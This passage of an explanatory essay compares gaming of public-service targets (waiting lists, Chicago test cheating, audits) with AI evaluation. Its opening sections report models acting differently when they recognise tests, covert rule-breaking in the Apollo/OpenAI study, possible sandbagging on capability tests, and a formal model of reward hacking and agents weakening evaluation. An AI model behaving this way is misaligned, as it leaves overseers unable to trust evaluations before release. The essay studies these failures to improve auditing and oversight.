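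Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably facing a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the technical report published with the model, recorded such remarks in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. The model may have recognised tests more often than this, because it can do so without writing it down. Some of the remarks may not have influenced what the model did next.

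The best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published with OpenAI in September 2025. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often showed that it recognised the tests. When the researchers altered this awareness, they found that recognising a test made the model act covertly less often, and not recognising one made it do so more often. Part of the improvement may therefore occur only in tests.

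How much this matters depends on how often the model recognises a test. The rate of bad behaviour that evaluators observe is

a × v + (1 − a) × u,

where a is the share of tests the model recognises, v is its rate of bad behaviour in those tests and u is its rate in the others. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that evaluators observe a rate of 0.4 per cent. If it recognises none of the tests, u is also 0.4 per cent. If it recognises half of them, u is 0.8 per cent, and if it recognises nine in ten, u is 4 per cent. The same passed test is consistent with all three.

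In real use, the model may behave more as it does in tests it doesn't recognise, so people deciding whether to release it often need to know u. Evaluators can estimate u only if they know a, and Ulurmak and Kurban stress that anyone making claims about evaluation awareness needs to state the conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. A figure of 13 per cent from one developer's audit is therefore not directly comparable with a figure from another's.

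A model might also deliberately underperform on dangerous-capability tests when it recognises them, and the resulting error would also favour release. The evidence from Apollo Research and OpenAI concerns covert actions and does not show how often models deliberately underperform on capability tests.

If training contains many artificial situations in which careful behaviour earns high marks, a model could learn to be careful in such situations without wanting to deceive its evaluators. An evaluator who sees only good test results cannot tell this habit apart from generally good behaviour or deliberate concealment.

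### A mathematical model of reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning high scores through gaps in the scoring without doing what the developer wanted. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that some reward hacking is unavoidable. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, replacing the worker with an AI model.

An answer has N aspects of quality, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, and evaluators measure only K of them. The AI model divides a fixed amount of effort, such as computing time, among all N, with diminishing returns on each. It behaves as if it gave each measured aspect a weight of

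λr + (1 − λ)w

and each unmeasured aspect a weight of

(1 − λ)w.

Here w is the aspect's value to the developer, r is the reward the evaluation attaches to it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the scores drive behaviour in place of the developer's real aims. The words "as if" are needed because the equations describe only how effort ends up distributed and do not assume that the AI model intends anything.

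#### What the proofs establish

The first result is that the AI model never puts more effort into the unmeasured aspects of an answer than the developer's ideal division of effort would give them. If every aspect receives some effort, the unmeasured ones receive less than that ideal, and the answer is worth less to the developer.

Suppose there are four aspects of equal value (w = 1), evaluators measure two of them with a reward of r = 1, and λ is 0.5. There are 4 units of effort to divide among the aspects, and the quality of each aspect is twice the square root of the effort spent on it.

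| | Effort on each measured aspect | Effort on each unmeasured aspect | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Under evaluation | 1.6 | 0.4 | 7.6 |

Measured quality rises by 26 per cent, unmeasured quality falls by 37 per cent, and the total falls by 5 per cent. The teacher model produced the same kind of output distortion, but the derivation here does not involve a teacher.

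The proof shows only that the loss is greater than zero. With λ at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the loss in the example shrinks to 0.03 per cent. The proof also assumes that λ is above zero, meaning that the scores already pull behaviour away from the developer's aims. Wang and Huang's formula implies that better training could make the distortion negligible, although they call it a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug.

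Wang and Huang also want to predict where distortion will appear. Since developers can often inspect the program that assigns rewards, they could compare each aspect's weight under evaluation with its true value before releasing a model. If the program rewards pleasing the user more than the developer would like, for example, they can expect flattery. The comparison correctly ranks aspects by distortion when all aspects are equally valuable and equally easy to improve. Wang and Huang also claim that a measured aspect gets too little effort whenever its reward is below its value, but this is wrong in the numerical example. With r at 0.9, each measured aspect still receives 1.57 units instead of the ideal 1, because effort withdrawn from unmeasured aspects moves to the measured ones.

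The second result concerns AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Each tool adds something to check, and so do many pairs of tools, because the agent may use one tool's output wrongly in another. If every pair matters, T tools produce at least

T + T(T − 1)/2

aspects of quality. Suppose evaluators can check five aspects per tool. With 10 tools they could cover at most 50 of 55 aspects, or 91 per cent. With 100 tools they could cover at most 500 of 5,050, or 10 per cent. Wang and Huang prove that the covered share falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. This follows from their assumptions, and the important one is that pairs of tools keep creating separate things to check.

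#### From less coverage to more distortion

Wang and Huang also conclude that distortion grows without limit as coverage falls. They base this on the first result, but that result only compares evaluation with the ideal and doesn't show how the loss changes with coverage. In the example, whether distortion grows as coverage falls depends on what happens to the rewards.

| Share of aspects measured | Loss if each measured aspect keeps a reward of 1 | Loss if the total reward is fixed and spread over the measured aspects |
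|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

In the middle column, the loss almost disappears because there is so little measured work to draw effort away from the rest. In the last column, nearly all the effort goes to the few measured aspects. The total reward there equals the number of aspects, so each measured aspect earns 2 points when evaluators measure half of them and 100 points when they measure one in a hundred. The last column may be closer to training on a single overall score, but choosing between the two requires an assumption that is not in the proof.

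Another claim is that broader evaluation and better training each make the other more valuable. This claim has an intuitive argument behind it but no proof, and it fails in the middle column when coverage is very low.

#### The conjectures

So far, the AI model has responded to a fixed evaluation. Wang and Huang also consider agents that reduce what evaluators can see, such as by producing work too complex to check properly. They name the first situation after Goodhart and the second after Campbell, although Campbell's own examples included many officials who distorted an indicator without damaging the system behind it.

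Wang and Huang first conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent starts to spend effort on weakening the evaluation. A weak agent gains more from doing the work, but each further improvement in the work brings a smaller reward, until the agent gains more from weakening the evaluation. Their second conjecture is that, just above this level, making the agent more capable could leave the developer worse off. Both conjectures also require the assumption that evaluation covers less as agents become more capable. Wang and Huang offer only a partial analysis and state that neither conjecture is a theorem.

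The paper leaves empirical tests of the whole framework to future work. One of its predictions is fairly easy to check: giving the same AI model more tools should make its work worse on the aspects nobody measures.

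## Designs that reduce distortion

Different distortions need different remedies, because an audit can detect a falsely reported waiting time but not a neglected patient. Each remedy also has drawbacks, such as taking up inspectors' time or being unfair to organisations that were already honest.

### Independent and unannounced audit

Independent audit is a remedy for misreporting. Bevan and Hood call the lack of systematic checks on English health data an "audit hole", and note that a suspicious observer might think it suited the government. A ministry that has promised shorter waits benefits from good figures whether or not they are true. Soviet officials who supervised factories had a similar conflict of interest. Their own success depended on the factories' indicators, so they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. At five of the nine English trusts that had adjusted their waiting lists,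 the practice was discovered only because outsiders pressed for answers.

Bevan and Hood want a new approach to auditing performance data, similar to the "Office of Performance Data" Robert Behn has advocated. They also want inspectors to visit at random and talk to staff. Research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia found that inspectors got a useful tip-off from an employee on almost every visit. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, staff were distressed by what was happening in children's heart surgery, so a visit might have uncovered the problem sooner than statistics alone.

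Visits also have no numerical threshold that a wrongdoer can stay below. The inquiry into Harold Shipman, the doctor who murdered his patients, recommended a method of monitoring deaths that, applied to historical data, would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would catch another killer, who would know the threshold and could keep his total below it. The method would also put many innocent doctors under suspicion.

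#### Altered test papers in Chicago

There is good evidence that auditors can detect falsified results. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, based their estimate of cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago on every answer that pupils in grades three to eight gave on a standard test between 1993 and 2000. To find classes whose scores jumped and then slumped, they ranked each class's gain against other classes on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

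(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 1.71. A good teacher's class might rank 0.95 and then 0.60, which scores 1.06.

Jacob and Levitt also looked for suspicious answer patterns, such as a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. The two signs often appeared together, which they treated as evidence of cheating because the signs are almost unrelated in honest classes.

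In spring 2002 the school district let them check this by retesting more than 100 classes under controlled conditions. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) also describes the experiment. The table gives each group's average gain since the previous spring, in points on the test's scale.

| Classes | Maths, first test | Maths, retest | Reading, first test | Reading, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
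| Most likely to have cheated | 30.0 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Weak teacher suspected of cheating | 17.3 | 6.8 | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 28.8 | 25.5 | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The maths results give the fairest comparison, because the most suspicious classes and those with large but apparently honest gains started with almost the same scores. On the retest, the suspicious classes fell by 10.7 points and the others by 3.3. If luck had produced the large gains in both groups, both should have fallen by similar amounts. The district used the results to start disciplinary action against some teachers, principals and other staff.

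The method still missed a lot of cheating. Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets themselves to test how often it would detect the changes. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it caught 4 per cent of cases. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught under 60 per cent, and only 34 per cent if they scattered the changes. But it wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of simulated classes in which half the pupils had honestly improved by six questions. The statistics are therefore a good way to choose classes for a retest, but they are unlikely to catch a teacher who cheats moderately.

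A cheaper precaution is to have someone other than the pupils' own teacher supervise the test. On Jacob and Levitt's strictest measure, which flagged 1.1 per cent of results, suspected cheating was about 0.7 percentage points more common when teachers tested their own pupils. The gap was almost as large among classes in the same school and year, so differences between schools explain little of it.

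#### Spreading a small audit budget

Auditors who can visit only a few organisations may deter nobody if they spread their visits evenly. Suppose hospital managers stop falsifying records only if the chance of an audit is at least 20 per cent, and auditors can visit ten of 200 hospitals a year. If every hospital has the same 5 per cent chance, none is deterred. If the auditors instead pick 50 hospitals at random and tell them that ten will be visited, each of the 50 faces a 20 per cent chance and has a reason to be honest that year. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that random periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

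### Uncertainty about what will count

Keeping part of the assessment secret mainly reduces output distortion, because neglecting work that might count becomes risky. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which parts the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood propose something similar for public services. The government would publish its procedure before the assessment and the full details only afterwards, so managers would not know everything in the meantime.

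Suppose a hospital has ten days of staff time to divide between waiting times and infection control. Each day earns three points if spent on waiting times and two if spent on infection control. At other hospitals the reverse is true, and the regulator does not know which hospitals are which. If both scores count equally, this hospital spends all ten days on waiting times. It earns 30 points there and none for infection control, which does not improve, so its average is 15.

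Now suppose the regulator tosses a coin afterwards to decide which score counts. Ten days on waiting times would earn either 30 points or none. Four days on waiting times and six on infection control would earn 12 points either way. A manager who would lose her job for scoring below 10 would have good reason to choose the second plan, which improves both services. A manager who cared only about her average result would still spend all ten days on waiting times.

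Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse this kind of lottery in a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. In their version, only the worker knows which of two tasks he finds easier. They prove that the employer does better with some transparent scheme if any of these conditions holds:

- The worker has no private knowledge of this kind.
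- He dislikes risk too little for the lottery to make him work on both tasks.
- The employer does not have enough need for balanced work.

Secret weights do better if, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, or if he strongly dislikes risk and the measures contain little luck. Measures with little luck are hard to find in public services, where scores are often noisy. The employer also has to pay the worker for bearing the extra risk that secrecy creates.

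Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares testing pupils with deterring drivers from speeding, and finds that the best rules depend on how hard it is to learn and how much monitoring costs. Suppose a test covers 10 of 100 topics, and knowing a tested topic is worth 10 points to a pupil. If the topics are secret, each of the 100 is worth 1 point on average. A pupil for whom learning a topic takes effort equivalent to half a point learns all 100, but one for whom it takes effort equivalent to 3 points learns none. If the teacher announces the topics, both pupils learn just those ten. Lazear concludes that pupils who find learning hard should know exactly what the test requires. By the same reasoning, a struggling hospital might give up if any part of its work could be assessed.

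Both arguments are theoretical, so they do not show how much secrecy would reduce gaming in a real service. Secret weights can also be criticized as unfair. In the example, two hospitals that did equally valuable work could get opposite verdicts because of a coin toss, and a chief executive could lose her job as a result. Random checks are much easier to defend, because an honest hospital should pass whichever day the inspector comes. Bevan and Hood's comparison with speed cameras partly fits this second approach, since drivers may know where the cameras are without knowing which ones are switched on.

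### Protocols, distributions and margins of error

Bird and colleagues recommend that a government write a protocol before monitoring any service. The protocol should set out the scheme's purpose, define each indicator, and explain how staff will collect, check, analyse and publish the data. It should also list the perverse behaviour the scheme might cause. This requirement responds to cases put to MPs in which practitioners foresaw such behaviour and the designers ignored it. Bird and colleagues also want the people being measured to have a substantial say in the design, and independent scrutineers to check for inappropriate changes to targets and interference in the analysis.

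A protocol makes it harder to choose a convenient definition after seeing the results. For example, a rule written beforehand would have determined how to score the hypothetical AI model that cheated on 30 of its 100 tasks. But a protocol also reduces flexibility, so it can preserve a bad definition. Bird and colleagues allow exceptional changes if the government documents them and assesses their effect, or starts again from a new baseline.

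Publishing the whole distribution of results exposes threshold effects. If an emergency department reports only that 95 per cent of patients left within four hours, outsiders cannot see whether many left at 3 hours and 55 minutes, or whether the other 5 per cent waited for ten hours. A full distribution would reveal both. But the target would still reward moving patients out just before the cut-off, and staff who knew that auditors looked for spikes could spread false times more evenly.

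Bird and colleagues also say that performance reports should always include a measure of uncertainty. For the hypothetical hospital where 15 of 500 heart patients died, the recorded rate is 3 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 4.9 per cent. Reporting the interval helps readers avoid overinterpreting the rate, but it does little to prevent gaming as long as the managers' jobs depend on whether the recorded rate is above 3 per cent.

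A ministry could instead act only when the whole interval was above 3 per cent. The hospital would then face no action until it had about 23 deaths. This would protect surgeons from ordinary bad luck, but there would still be a cut-off. Smaller hospitals could also reach higher death rates before the ministry acted, because their intervals are wider.

### Paired indicators

The protocol's list of likely side effects can also help a regulator pair an indicator with a second one that would get worse if managers gamed the first. Overdue follow-ups and deaths among patients whom surgeons refused are examples of second indicators. Pairing is meant mainly to reduce output distortion and the avoidance of risky cases.

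Suppose a manoeuvre improves the first indicator by g and worsens the second by h, and the second has w times the weight of the first. The manoeuvre pays only if

g > w × h.

If the Bristol Eye Hospital could see one more new patient on time for each follow-up it delayed, and both counted equally, it would gain nothing by delaying follow-ups. If a delayed follow-up counted half as much as a new patient seen on time, the hospital would still gain by delaying them.

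Pairing indicators does little about misreporting, and it catches only the forms of gaming that someone has foreseen. At Bristol, it would have shown that the hospital had too few appointments, but it would not have added any. The case for pairing rests mostly on such reasoning about incentives, not on trials.

### Inspection before sanctions

If missing a target leads to an inspection instead of an automatic penalty, managers have less reason to manipulate a result close to the cut-off. Inspection also reduces misinterpretation of the indicator. Suppose five of 100 hospitals provide bad care, and an indicator flags four of them along with ten acceptable ones. Automatic penalties would punish all ten acceptable hospitals. If inspectors visited the 14 flagged hospitals and judged nine in ten correctly, they would penalize three or four bad hospitals and about one acceptable one.

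England's experience is a serious objection to relying on inspection alone. Waits fell in England, where failure had consequences, and rose in Wales, where it had few. A government that removed the consequences might therefore reduce gaming but also lose much of the improvement.

However, inspection can come before a sanction without replacing it. In Chicago, classes that looked suspicious statistically were retested before the district took disciplinary action. The comparison of UK countries does not show whether this slower approach would have shortened waiting times in England as much. It seems reasonable to keep firm consequences for waiting times, if the figures are audited, and to use noisier indicators such as death rates only to decide where to inspect.

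Inspection requires skilled people, and their discretion can make decisions less predictable. In 2006, Bevan and Hood thought England was moving away from inspection. The new system relied more on self-assessment and existing data than on visits. The government had also made a commission with no staff based in NHS organisations responsible for auditing data quality.

### Which remedies transfer to AI releases

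An AI model can learn the answers to a published test during training. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping some questions secret (a *held-out* test) or by replacing the questions regularly. These precautions help more when the developer wants a high score, as on tests of safe behaviour, than when it may want a low one, as on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Secret questions also make it harder for other researchers to repeat a test. Scores on new questions can't be compared with those of earlier models unless evaluators test those models again. Neither precaution stops a model from detecting that it is being tested.

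#### Outside evaluators and the effort they make

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reviewed outside testing as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. They often had only days to work, rarely more than a few weeks, and they had a fraction of the developer's staff and computing power.

These limits matter most on dangerous-capability tests, because weak testing favours release even when the tester is independent. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each hour of testing has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. One evaluator working for 40 hours would have a 33 per cent chance of finding it, while a team working for 500 hours would have a more than 99 per cent chance. If a report said only "no dangerous ability found", readers could not tell which amount of testing had been done.

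Evaluators should therefore report their elicitation effort, including the hours, attempts, tools and computing power they used. Like a margin of error, this helps readers judge how much confidence to place in a low score. Brundage and colleagues found that public reports often left out details of method. Reporting these details takes little work, although some could help people misuse the model.

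Better access would let outsiders check more than the developer's chosen test. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the technology and organisation needed for the top two levels do not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine whole companies, because an audit of one model could miss a riskier internal version, and its findings could go out of date within days if the developer gave the model new tools or relaxed its filters. Several of these researchers work for organisations that carry out such assessments and could gain from more auditing, including METR and Apollo Research.

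#### Written safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a reviewer can challenge step by step before a release, which makes it somewhat like a measurement protocol. Aviation and nuclear power use similar methods. The main weakness is that the developer chooses the evidence, so an outside reviewer needs to see what the safety case leaves out. Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about letting companies certify too much of their own work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use safety cases, but it is unclear whether a safety case would stop a company from releasing an unsafe model that it was eager to sell.

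#### What was in place by late 2026

Some outside evaluation had already become routine. The European code of practice requires developers who sign it to undergo independent evaluation, at least when they can find qualified assessors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A company can withdraw a pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, so a legal duty would be more secure. Illinois has an audit law, but the value of any such law depends on what auditors may see and who appoints them.

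There is some evidence that outside evaluation works. According to Brundage and colleagues, government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. METR's review may also have influenced Anthropic. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been met, though it gave other reasons for doing so.

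These cases show that outsiders can find problems, but not how many they miss. Jacob and Levitt's experiment with altered answer sheets suggests a way to find out. Researchers could build known faults into test models and count how many the auditors find without being told what to look for. They could also vary the auditors' time and access to see which makes more difference.

### Who pays and chooses the auditor

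AI evaluators get their money from philanthropy and from the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may become too lenient, perhaps without realising it. They cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients.

Who chooses the auditor can matter as much as who pays. If each of five auditors has an independent 20 per cent chance of approving an unsafe model, a developer that can consult all five privately and publish only one opinion has a 67 per cent chance of getting an approval. If a regulator assigned one auditor at random, the chance would be 20 per cent. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that prevent this kind of shopping, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also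 favour a separate body to supervise the auditors, like the one that supervises accountants in the United States.

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still depend on them for access. If it publishes a harsh report, the developer may not let it see the next model. Evaluators therefore need both independent funding and a right of access that developers cannot withdraw.

Money for audits could come from insurers, a regulator's fund, or a levy on the whole industry. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate findings because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but some exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. A levy would separate payment from the choice of auditor, although somebody would still have to run it and judge the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend an arrangement because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives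 work. They estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on specialised safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, so even an independent regulator would have few qualified auditors to choose from.
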